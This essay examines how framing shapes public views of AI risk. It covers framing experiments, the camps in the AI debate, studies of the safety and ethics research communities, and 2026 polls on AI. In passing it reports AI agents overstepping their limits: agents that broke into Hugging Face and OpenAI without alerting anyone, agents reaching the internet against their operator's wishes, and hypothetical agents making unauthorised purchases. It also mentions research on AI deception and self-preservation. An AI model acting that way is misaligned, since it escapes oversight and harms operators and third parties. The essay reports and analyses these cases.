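# How framing shapes public understanding of AI risk and of autonomous AI agents

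## What framing is, and what near-term autonomy risk means

Framing is presenting an issue in a way that emphasises some aspects and obscures others. A *frame* is one such presentation, and a *framing effect* is a change in judgement or choice that the presentation causes. A newspaper can cover artificial intelligence (AI) as a technology that might end human life, as a source of biased hiring and lost jobs, or as software that now books, buys and deletes things for its users with little supervision. Each frame gives readers a different idea of what the danger is and who should deal with it.

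*AI agents* are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions with limited human direction. In 2025 and 2026, some agents acted outside the limits their operators had set, and the public had to interpret these events using frames developed for other dangers. Researchers do not yet know whether concrete, grounded cases help people judge such risks better than abstract arguments or extreme scenarios do. This is partly because most studies measure only whether a message persuades people, and a message can do that without making their judgement more accurate.

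### The disease problem

In the classic experiment on framing, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 people. Program B offered a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. 72% preferred Program A. A second group of 155 students read the same story with the same options reworded. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. This time only 22% chose Program C, and 78% chose Program D.

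Programs A and C are the same program, with 200 survivors and 400 deaths. B and D are the same gamble, which also leaves 200 survivors on average. The wording alone changed the share of people choosing the sure option by 50 percentage points.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their model of how people choose under risk. In the model, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit matters less than the one before, so the step from $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120. The square root function has this shape and can serve as an example. If the reference point is that everyone dies, saving 200 people for certain has a value of √200, or about 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of a third of √600, or about 8.2, so the sure option looks better. If the reference point is that nobody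 dies, the sure option counts as a loss of √400, or 20, while the gamble counts as a loss of two-thirds of √600, or about 16.3, so the gamble looks less bad. In the model, people also tend to give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they should, which strengthens both preferences.

The result has replicated well, though the later effects are often smaller. *Online panels in social science research* reports a repeat of the experiment on several internet samples. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, 73.7% chose the sure option when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 41.0% when they were described as deaths, a gap of about 33 points. Among participants on a second platform, Prime Panels, who passed a screener, the figures were 63.7% and 37.1%, a gap of about 27 points. The gap in the original experiment was 50 points. About a quarter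 of the Mechanical Turk workers had seen the problem before, but this made no detectable difference to the size of the effect.

*Reference-Point Theory* lists several other features of the task that do affect the results, including how sympathetic the victims are, how soon the outcomes arrive and whether participants have to give reasons for their choice. The two wordings also may not mean the same thing to readers. "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, and a reader could take it to mean at least 200. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* describes a 2001 experiment in which the political scientist James Druckman stated both halves of the sure option, the 200 saved and the 400 dead, and the framing effect disappeared. The reviewers consider the reason unclear, but a complete description seems to be a good defence against this kind of framing.

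Wording can also change how safe a precaution seems. Tversky and Kahneman cite an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine less attractive when it was described as effective in half of all cases than when it was described as fully effective against one of two equally likely virus strains. A company's description of its AI safeguards could have the same effect. A monitor that catches half of an agent's forbidden actions might sound unreliable, while one that catches every forbidden payment but no forbidden deletions might sound like it solves part of the problem, even if both miss the same number of actions.

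### Equivalence and emphasis

The disease problem is a case of *equivalence framing*, which states the same facts in different but logically equivalent words. *Emphasis framing* stresses one consideration over another, so the content differs too. The communication scholar Robert Entman described framing in this broader sense in 1993, as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text. By his account, the selection promotes a definition of the problem, an explanation of its causes, a moral evaluation or a remedy. A story about a chatbot can promote all four in a few paragraphs and contain no false statements.

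In a 2007 review of framing theory, Dennis Chong and James Druckman described a person's attitude towards an object as a weighted sum of their evaluations of it on each relevant point. Suppose somebody is deciding whether to let an AI agent pay the household bills. They rate the time saved at +3 and the possibility of an unauthorised payment at −4. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, their attitude is +0.9, which is mildly favourable. An article that dwells on unauthorised payments might shift the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, which would lower the attitude to −1.2 even though neither rating had changed. Other messages add a point that the reader had never considered, and one article will often do both.

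Most framing studies about AI are of the emphasis kind, largely because equivalence framing needs facts precise enough to restate. An experimenter cannot restate the probability of human extinction from AI as a probability of survival, because there is no agreed figure. "AI may take your job" and "AI may end humanity" describe different risks, so they are not equivalent either. Equivalence framing is possible where good numbers exist. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on the company's own research tasks that would take a human two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI summarised this by saying that agents now complete nearly half of such tasks. A sceptic could describe the same estimate by saying that agents still fail at more than half.

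Someone who prefers Program A to B and also D to C has made a mistake that anyone can demonstrate without knowing anything about diseases, because the two preferences contradict each other. But someone who becomes more worried about agents after reading that an agent can spend money from a stored card may have learned something, or may now be far too worried. A researcher can't tell which from the change of opinion alone, and needs an outside standard, such as a record of how often agents actually do this.

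### Near-term autonomy risk and its boundaries

*Near-term autonomy risk* is the risk that AI agents that exist now or are expected soon will act on their own in ways their operators have not authorised. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent to work. The definition includes unauthorised actions even if they do no damage, and excludes harmful actions that fall within the agent's instructions.

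*Misuse* is harm that people do deliberately with the help of AI. If a fraudster tells an email agent to write to a thousand pensioners and pose as their bank, the danger comes from the operator, whose instructions the agent is following. If an office worker asks the same agent to tidy an inbox and it cancels a supplier's contract because it mistook the reminders for clutter, that is an autonomy problem. The distinction is less clear when an outsider plants instructions in an email for the agent to find. The operator didn't authorise the agent's resulting actions, but a person did intend them, so such cases fit better under misuse.

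*Immediate harms* are harms that AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. A recruitment agent that is told to rank applicants and consistently ranks older people lower causes immediate harm while staying within its authority. The same agent poses an autonomy risk if it was told to draft a shortlist and also sends the rejection letters. The distinction depends on the type of failure and has little to do with timing, because unauthorised actions also occur already.

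*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. A software travel agent that is supposed to compare fares but buys a non-refundable ticket has exceeded its permission. The customer loses some money, complains and removes the card from the account. This differs from the existential case because someone can step in afterwards, although some researchers see a common cause behind both.

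That common cause is usually called *loss of control*, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale from earlier work that sorts cases by severity and by how hard the consequences are to interrupt. A *deviation* is mild and easy to interrupt. *Bounded* loss of control is severe, but people can still end it. *Strict* loss of control is severe and persistent. The unwanted plane ticket is a deviation. Near-term autonomy risk covers deviations and bounded cases, while existential risk from AI acting on its own belongs at the strict end. The paper also distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system works around human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can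 no longer follow them. Passive loss of control can develop gradually and unnoticed in an organisation without any agent breaking a rule, so it lies mostly outside the definition used for near-term autonomy risk.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the human side and defines being in control as being able to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Among other things, a person must be able to keep sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening in time. By this standard, people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence, and a loss at one level need not mean a loss at every level. The traveller has lost control of one purchase but still controls the holiday budget. The definition is helpful for everyday cases, but it is broad enough to include many failures that don't involve AI.

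### Between two familiar stories

Public argument about AI often follows one of two familiar stories. In one, companies deploy flawed systems and identifiable people suffer now. In the other, a future system far more capable than any human escapes control and humanity does not recover. Near-term autonomy risk fits neither story well. Real incidents have already occurred, including the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour in that breach. But many of the individual losses are small, and much of the reason to care about them is the harm that similar behaviour might do in a more capable agent with wider access. People who know only the first story may see the unwanted ticket as a result of buggy software, while those steeped in the second may see it as the start of a catastrophe.

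Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 empirical studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged the overall case "weakly plausible". They say the phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Many of the risk signals came from artificial settings, and none of the studies scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real deployment. The systems studied also dated from mid-2025 or earlier. A writer who reports that experts find loss of control only weakly plausible is therefore framing the finding, because many readers will take the phrase to mean "unlikely".

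Agents' abilities have meanwhile grown quickly. METR tracks them with the *time horizon*, the task length at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. It measures task length by how long skilled humans take, and makes the prediction by fitting a curve to the agent's results on a set of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, an OpenAI model that METR added to its list in August 2025. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

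Time horizons are easy to misread. METR explains that the hours measure how long a task would take a person, which indicates its difficulty. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not have to run unattended for two hours, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times assume someone new to the project, such as a freelancer in the first days of a contract, and the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A time horizon also does not measure how often an agent oversteps its permissions. It relates to autonomy risk more indirectly. People hand over longer pieces of work as agents become able to finish them, and an agent that completes a day's work in a few hours leaves its operator less time to notice a mistake.

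### Four outcomes that studies measure

Researchers who test messages about AI risk look for changes in four things. *Concern* is how worried people are, usually on a scale from "not at all" to "very". *Salience* is how high people rank an issue among important problems. *Policy support* is whether they favour a particular measure, such as a rule that agents must ask before spending money. *Accuracy* is how well their beliefs match the facts. For beliefs about likelihood, this means *calibration*, which is how closely the probabilities people state match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated person gives each of a hundred events a 20% chance, about twenty of them occur.

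A person can easily score high on one of these four outcomes and low on another. Someone may be very worried about AI agents and still rank them far below the cost of housing. Someone else may support strict rules mainly because they dislike technology companies. Researchers can measure the first three outcomes with a questionnaire alone, but they also need an answer key to measure accuracy, which helps to explain why few studies test it.

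Suppose agents take an unauthorised action in 5 out of every 1,000 tasks, and two people each guess the rate is 1 in 1,000. After reading about a real incident, one raises the guess to 4 in 1,000 and the other to 50 in 1,000. A survey of concern would probably count the article as a success with both readers, and a larger success with the second, even though the second reader's estimate is now ten times too high.

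## The camps in the argument over AI risk

Most people hear about an incident with an AI agent from someone who already has a view of AI, such as a researcher, a company executive or a columnist. Four positions dominate the English-language argument. Each contains most of the elements Entman found in frames, including a problem, a cause and a remedy. Each also suggests a different interpretation of incidents in which an agent exceeds its permissions.

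### Existential risk

People in this camp think that a *superintelligence*, an AI system far more capable than any human, could wipe out humanity or permanently take control of its future. The bluntest statement of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three explicit premises in the book: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The book also assumes, with little defense, that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals.

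That premise makes agents central, because a system that only answered questions honestly might be safe however clever it was. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), quote MIRI's argument that goal-oriented behaviour is economically useful and that the leading companies are trying to produce it. MIRI attributes the risk to competition between developers as well as the technical difficulty of giving a system the right goals. It wants an international agreement that could halt development, which it calls an "off switch". People in this camp see a misbehaving agent mainly as a sign that developers do not control what their systems pursue.

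Many people hold a weaker version of this view. Elon Musk, for example, thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will turn out badly, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in September 2026 while his company continued to build frontier models.

The camp's best-known document is the Statement on AI Risk, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It is a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was easy to sign because it gave no probability, cause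 or remedy. The headlines about extinction surprised one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier. He wrote on his blog that he did not expect AI to cause extinction and had read the statement as placing AI among the serious risks that do not call for panic.

### Present harms and corporate power

Four months later, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, Schneier (2023) sided with people who want to address the harm AI already does. His examples include racist policing, hiring systems that rate feminine-coded résumés lower, and the traumatic, badly paid work that contractors in Kenya did for OpenAI. Many of these critics suspect that talk of extinction distracts from such harms.

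Researchers who worry about present harms look for the cause of those harms in the institutions around the software. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that these researchers blame social systems that encode and spread old inequalities, whereas researchers who worry about catastrophe often blame a badly specified objective. Making a system pursue its objective more reliably is no improvement if the objective serves the wrong people.

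Schneier wants companies to be open about how they develop AI, and a publicly directed AI project to compete with them. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after Google dismissed her, goes further and defends the right to refuse to build harmful systems. DAIR also wants the communities that AI affects to help formulate research problems and be paid for it, according to the research philosophy that Oldenburg and Papyshev quote. Engineers sometimes object that calls for justice are too vague to guide the design of a model.

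Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that ethics researchers are more openly concerned with harm to people who interact with agents. Safety researchers tend to study agents that act by themselves or with other agents. Some critics doubt that loss of control is worth worrying about, because deployed systems often cannot do what their makers advertise. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made that argument in 2022, and it still applies to many ordinary products. It is weaker now that OpenAI has disclosed that swarms of its agents hacked Hugging Face and OpenAI itself without alerting anyone (Texas Public Radio, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, 2026).

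### Acceleration

Accelerationists see delay as the main danger because they expect AI to advance medicine, raise living standards and take over dangerous work. Texas Public Radio distinguishes *effective accelerationists*, who want rapid progress for these benefits, from the *tech right*, who add that the United States must stay ahead of China. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, is the best-known advocate of both views. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology".

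Accelerationists blame regulators and the people who frighten them. In *The AI tribes vying for power*, Hausenloy (2025) traces this attitude partly to nuclear power, where environmentalists warned of catastrophe and regulation then crippled the industry. Accelerationists want to let companies build and to keep special rules for AI to a minimum. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) adds that the tech right wants a single federal law to override state rules.

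Andreessen describes AI as a multiplier of human intelligence. In another 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called it code that people own and control, and dismissed as superstition the idea that it could develop murderous motives. Someone who agrees can regard an agent's unauthorised purchase as an ordinary defect that the seller has strong reason to fix. The seller has less reason to fix a defect that harms someone who is not a customer, as happened at Hugging Face.

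### AI as normal technology

The fourth position takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Their argument depends on the delay between an invention and its effects. Researchers find a new method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations slowly rearrange their work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI does good or harm only when people deploy it, and that society therefore has many chances to intervene, however fast the research moves.

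They worry most about familiar harms, such as job losses, inequality, surveillance and concentrated power, and expect these to come from people and organisations that use AI for their own ends. They propose *resilience*, which means improving society's ability to deal with unpredicted developments. They oppose *nonproliferation*, or keeping the most powerful models in a few hands, because it would concentrate power further. Many people in the existential-risk camp want that kind of restriction.

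Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe from AI that acts against its makers' intentions a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to show whether it is. They liken it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Unless somebody deflected the asteroid, the true chance was either 0% or 100%, and further measurements could settle which. By contrast, if an analyst gives nuclear war a 10% chance, no measurement is likely to settle the true figure. "Speculative", like Uuk and colleagues' "weakly plausible", is easy to misread as "unlikely".

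Narayanan and Kapoor base their view of agents on how organisations adopt technology. They argue that if a robot broke traffic laws because it was told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with larger decisions. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people can control AI without *aligning* it (making its aims match their own), and that this does not seem particularly hard. In 2026, agents at a leading AI company got onto the internet against its wishes and broke into another firm, and these incidents count against that confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they had always relied on defences outside the model, and that the defences in these incidents were too weak.

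### How separate the research communities are

The dispute between the first two camps resembles one in universities and laboratories between researchers in *AI safety* and *AI ethics*. Safety research focuses on keeping powerful systems under control, while ethics research focuses on fairness, accountability and the effects of systems already in use.

Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of its keywords that came from the safety list. Papers with keywords from only one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and the rest counted as mixed. They categorized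 authors the same way.

Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations linked people in the same category, well above what chance would produce. Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics. The share was still 86.4% when the researchers randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, because a few people have so many co-authors that most chains would run through them whatever their field.

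Other results also point to a modest gap. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were linked through co-authors, compared with 21.5% under random labels, but only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were. The method may also exaggerate the split, because it automatically classes a paper that matches a single keyword as pure. Even so, 51% of authors with two or more papers were classed as mixed. Researchers can also read and use each other's work without writing a paper together.

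Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at how papers in one field treat the other. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and the output of 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model read the papers and scored each from 1 to 4 on two scales. *Engagement* is how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions, and *integration* is how far it brings the concerns of both fields together. With scores of 3 and 4 counting as high, this gives four types of paper:

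| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement: 95.4% of papers | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers |

Open hostility is very rare in the research literature, appearing in fewer than one paper in a hundred. It is more common in ethics (1.48% of papers) than in safety (0.34%). Most papers do not discuss the other field, but it is hard to know how much that means. A paper on bias in facial recognition has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence, and the study does not compare ethics and safety with other neighbouring fields. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. The researchers' ratings at first agreed with the model's at only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose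 to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their ratings.

Safety researchers point out that agents that are safe alone may not be safe in a group, and ethics researchers point out that agents built from the same components may share the same weaknesses. Yet only six of the papers that engaged with the other field or combined the two fields' concerns dealt with how groups of AI systems can fail together.

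Oldenburg and Papyshev took one manifesto from each of three camps (MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and DAIR's research philosophy) and compared what they say about the future, the social order, the role of science and how much people can change. The three texts advocate very different futures, but according to Oldenburg and Papyshev, they all tend to treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the text's own remedy, whether that is a global halt, free markets or grassroots resistance. A warning of this kind assumes that people can still act on it. Because Oldenburg and Papyshev chose the camps in advance and used one text for each, their study can show how prominent organisations and people argue but not how many camps there are.

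Two labels may also be too few to describe the researchers themselves. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics and offered them four research areas to choose from. Of these people, 32 chose technical work, 26 sociotechnical work, 25 governance and 10 normative questions. The survey recruited mainly through a conference that aims to unite the two fields, so it probably overrepresents people who are comfortable working across both.

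### Too stupid or too smart

In *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* (2026), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants to stop the race to superintelligence, divides people who worry about AI by their reasons. Some think AI is dangerous because it is not intelligent enough. They point to biased loan decisions and invented facts, and call language models "stochastic parrots". Others, including Häggström, think AI is dangerous because it is becoming too intelligent.

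He once hoped that the two groups could unite against the AI companies, since both want strict regulation, but he now doubts it. He complains that people who see AI as stupid play down its abilities even when those abilities are the danger. His example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 because it was so good at cyberattacks. He thinks that playing down such abilities makes it harder to build the public pressure that a halt would need.

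The distinction explains why two people can support the same law and still expect very different things from the next generation of agents. But it doesn't fit everyone. A critic of corporate power may fear facial recognition more when it makes no mistakes, because it is then better for surveillance. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become very capable but think its limits will come from the world around it.

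Incidents with agents do not all support one side either. The inbox agent that cancelled a supplier's contract understood too little, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face were dangerous because they were good at hacking. The same agent could easily make both kinds of mistake, and someone who has settled on one explanation will probably be slow to recognise the other.

### How several positions become two

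Reporters need short names for these groups, but the usual ones leave out a good deal. In the 2000s, *doomer* meant someone who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society. It later spread to pessimists about the climate, and by 2023 it was a common word for people who fear AI, though it is usually other people who call them that. Accelerationists chose their own name. *Effective accelerationism* began on Twitter in 2022 as a play on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much of the research on AI safety.

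The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) applies the word "doomer" to both Amodei, who builds frontier models, and Yudkowsky, who thinks nobody should build them. The word also suggests that the person believes disaster is certain. Someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks things will probably turn out well, and may still want strict rules, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down.

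Milder labels can be misread too. Narayanan and Kapoor write that *AI as Technology* would have been a better title than *AI as Normal Technology* in an ideal world, because some readers took "normal" to mean mundane. A reviewer on the legal review site Jotwell praises the phrase as a catchy slogan but expects people to misinterpret it. The reviewer also points out that the argument does not extend to laws about present harms such as deepfakes, though someone who knows only the slogan could easily think it does.

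Party politics has pushed the groups together more forcefully. In 2023 Schneier counted three factions: "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors", who talk about AI in terms of national security and competition. But a vote on a bill has only two sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that sceptics of catastrophic risk came together as a camp in 2024, especially during the debate over California's AI safety bill. That debate temporarily united the bill's opponents, including investors who disliked regulation and academics who feared it would harm freely available models.

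Elections have a similar effect. Gage counts six factions in American AI politics: the tech right, AI safety, AI ethics, AI populists, MAGA populists and pragmatists. But a tracker of spending in the 2026 midterm elections sorts AI-focused super PACs (political groups that can spend without limit) into only two categories, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". Of the $72.3 million these groups spent, $27.9 million came from the tech right and $44.4 million from AI safety and AI populist groups combined. Gage objects that the two labels hide the factions behind them. A voter who wants to rein in AI companies may have no opinion about superintelligence.

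### People and proposals that fit neither side

Even a single company can be hard to place in one camp. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has been on both sides. The New York Times reports that he signed the extinction statement in 2023 and told the Senate he favoured regulating powerful models. By mid-2025 he was describing progress as gradual and manageable, and in September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, he said it might be time to slow down. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to the main pro-innovation network, according to Gage.

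Neither American party has a single position on AI. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes three camps among conservatives alone. The sceptics, who include Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis, worry about jobs, children and the power of a small technological elite. On that last point they sound much like left-wing critics. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* likewise groups Gebru with the conservative analyst Klon Kitchen because both fear what powerful people will do with AI. Hausenloy found tension within the Trump administration as early as February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance promised in one speech to deregulate AI, defeat America's adversaries and put workers first.

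Opponents can also share an argument. Accelerationists accuse safety-minded companies of seeking regulation to crush smaller rivals. Schneier made a similar charge in 2023, writing that the rules Altman and Mark Zuckerberg wanted would be expensive to follow and would probably protect the leading companies. The accelerationists conclude that there should be fewer rules, while Schneier wants governments to use rules known to limit corporate power.

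Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting powerful models might help to contain a superintelligence, and that spreading open models might release one. But they argue that if AI is a normal technology, restriction mainly strengthens the companies that already lead. They think a compromise between the two views would probably be inconsistent, because each view is a coherent whole. In September 2025 they were nevertheless working on a statement of common ground with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. They also say that some measures, such as greater transparency, help whichever view is right.

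Different camps may often be able to support the same rules for agents for different reasons. For example, a law might require companies to give each agent only the access it needs for its task and to keep a record of what it does. Safety researchers could support the law because it would limit the harm an agent could do if its goals were wrong. Critics of corporate power could support it because the record would show which company to hold responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor could support it because limiting access is a basic principle of computer security. Accelerationists might well object to the legal requirement, but many of their companies would want the same limits on any agent that could spend their money.

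## What polls find, and how question wording changes the answer

How many people say they share these views depends partly on how pollsters word the question. Events in September 2026 gave pollsters much to ask about. Two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The Polish news site Interia, in *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?*, quotes his claim that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could destroy humanity before the end of the decade. The Straits Times reported in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* that Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. On 12 September Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown, which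 Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed, but President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings.

Five national polls came out over the next four weeks. Quinnipiac University published its poll in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and CBS News published one by the firm YouGov in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a poll that the London firm Public First ran for Politico. The Straits Times reported a poll by Reuters and Ipsos. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, announced the fifth in Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

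| Poll | Dates and sample | Danger | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September; 2,064 adults, online | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity: 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 15% very small, 7% none | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September; 2,051 adults | Most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people; even more worry that people will use it to do harm | Slow down, but do not stop |
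| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September; 1,277 adults, online | Effect on society: 39% negative, 11% positive | A slowdown would be a good thing 55%, a bad thing 13% |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September; adults nationwide | Concern about a threat to human survival: 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down (two of four options) |
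| AP-NORC | September, released 8 October; adults nationwide | About 8 in 10 call it extremely or very important that the government keeps AI under human control | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

### Concern is not the same as risk

Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures concern and the second measures how large people think the risk is.

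Concern depends on how likely an outcome seems, how bad it would be, and how much a person dwells on it. A mother might give the end of humanity a 2% chance. She may well tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, because 2% is far too high a risk to her children, and tell Politico that the risk is very small. She would then be part of Quinnipiac's 73% but not Politico's 63%. Her brother, who gives it a 30% chance but expects it long after his death, would be counted only in Politico's figure, because he says that he is not so concerned and that the risk is significant.

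The answer options also affect the results. Two of Quinnipiac's four answers count as concern, while three of Politico's five count as at least moderate risk. Politico also offered nothing between "moderate" and "very small", so anyone who thought the risk was small but real had to overstate or understate it. One person might call Hubinger's 10% "moderate" and another might call it "significant". Neither poll asked for a number, so the results can't show whether the public's estimates are too high or too low.

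The polls agree more closely when only the stronger answers are counted. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned, and in Politico's, 37% called the risk significant or almost certain. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports a third poll, from October, by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. About a third of American adults seem to give a strong answer however the question is worded, though they may not be the same people each time.

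Results vary more when polls ask what is "likely". In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of respondents said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. The following summer, only 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely in a poll that Jain (2026) presented in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The samples differ, and "destroy humanity" is looser than "go extinct", which may explain part of the gap. Fear is unlikely to have halved between the two polls.

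Headlines omit most of these distinctions. Quinnipiac's own headline gave the 73% without mentioning that nearly half of those people were only somewhat concerned. The website Futurism turned Politico's 63% into *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), and Common Dreams ran *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, although the question was about risk, not feelings. Common Dreams also quotes Politico's summary that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day". Taken literally, that figure is too low, because the 15% who chose "very small" also think it could happen.

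### Harm by people or harm by agents

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Fifty-two percent chose humans, 33% chose agents, 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

Quinnipiac's figures show how many people put each danger first, so someone slightly more worried about human users counts the same as someone not worried about agents at all. The figures therefore don't quite support the conclusion of Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. The CBS poll found the same order but reported majorities for both worries, which is possible only if people can name both. Anyone who saw only Quinnipiac's 33% could easily think that only a minority feared autonomous AI.

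Quinnipiac's forced choice conceals how many people are concerned about human survival. Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults have this concern but only 33% put agents first, so at least 40% are concerned about survival and did not choose agents. Some of them probably expect a person to cause the catastrophe with AI's help, since the survival question does not specify who or what would be responsible.

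The choice also requires people to tell the two dangers apart, which is hard when a criminal plants instructions for an agent to follow. The 33% is little evidence of how people view near-term autonomy risk, because "harm to humanity" doesn't naturally describe mistakes like an agent buying the wrong plane ticket. AP-NORC's item on human control is somewhat more relevant, but it asked people to rate a goal they could endorse without giving anything up, and about as many gave the same rating to protecting workers.

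### Stop, pause or slow down

Campaigners could choose from a wide range of poll results about pace. Depending on the poll, 30% of Americans want to stop, 48% want a pause, 55% think a slowdown would be good, or 77% want to stop or slow down.

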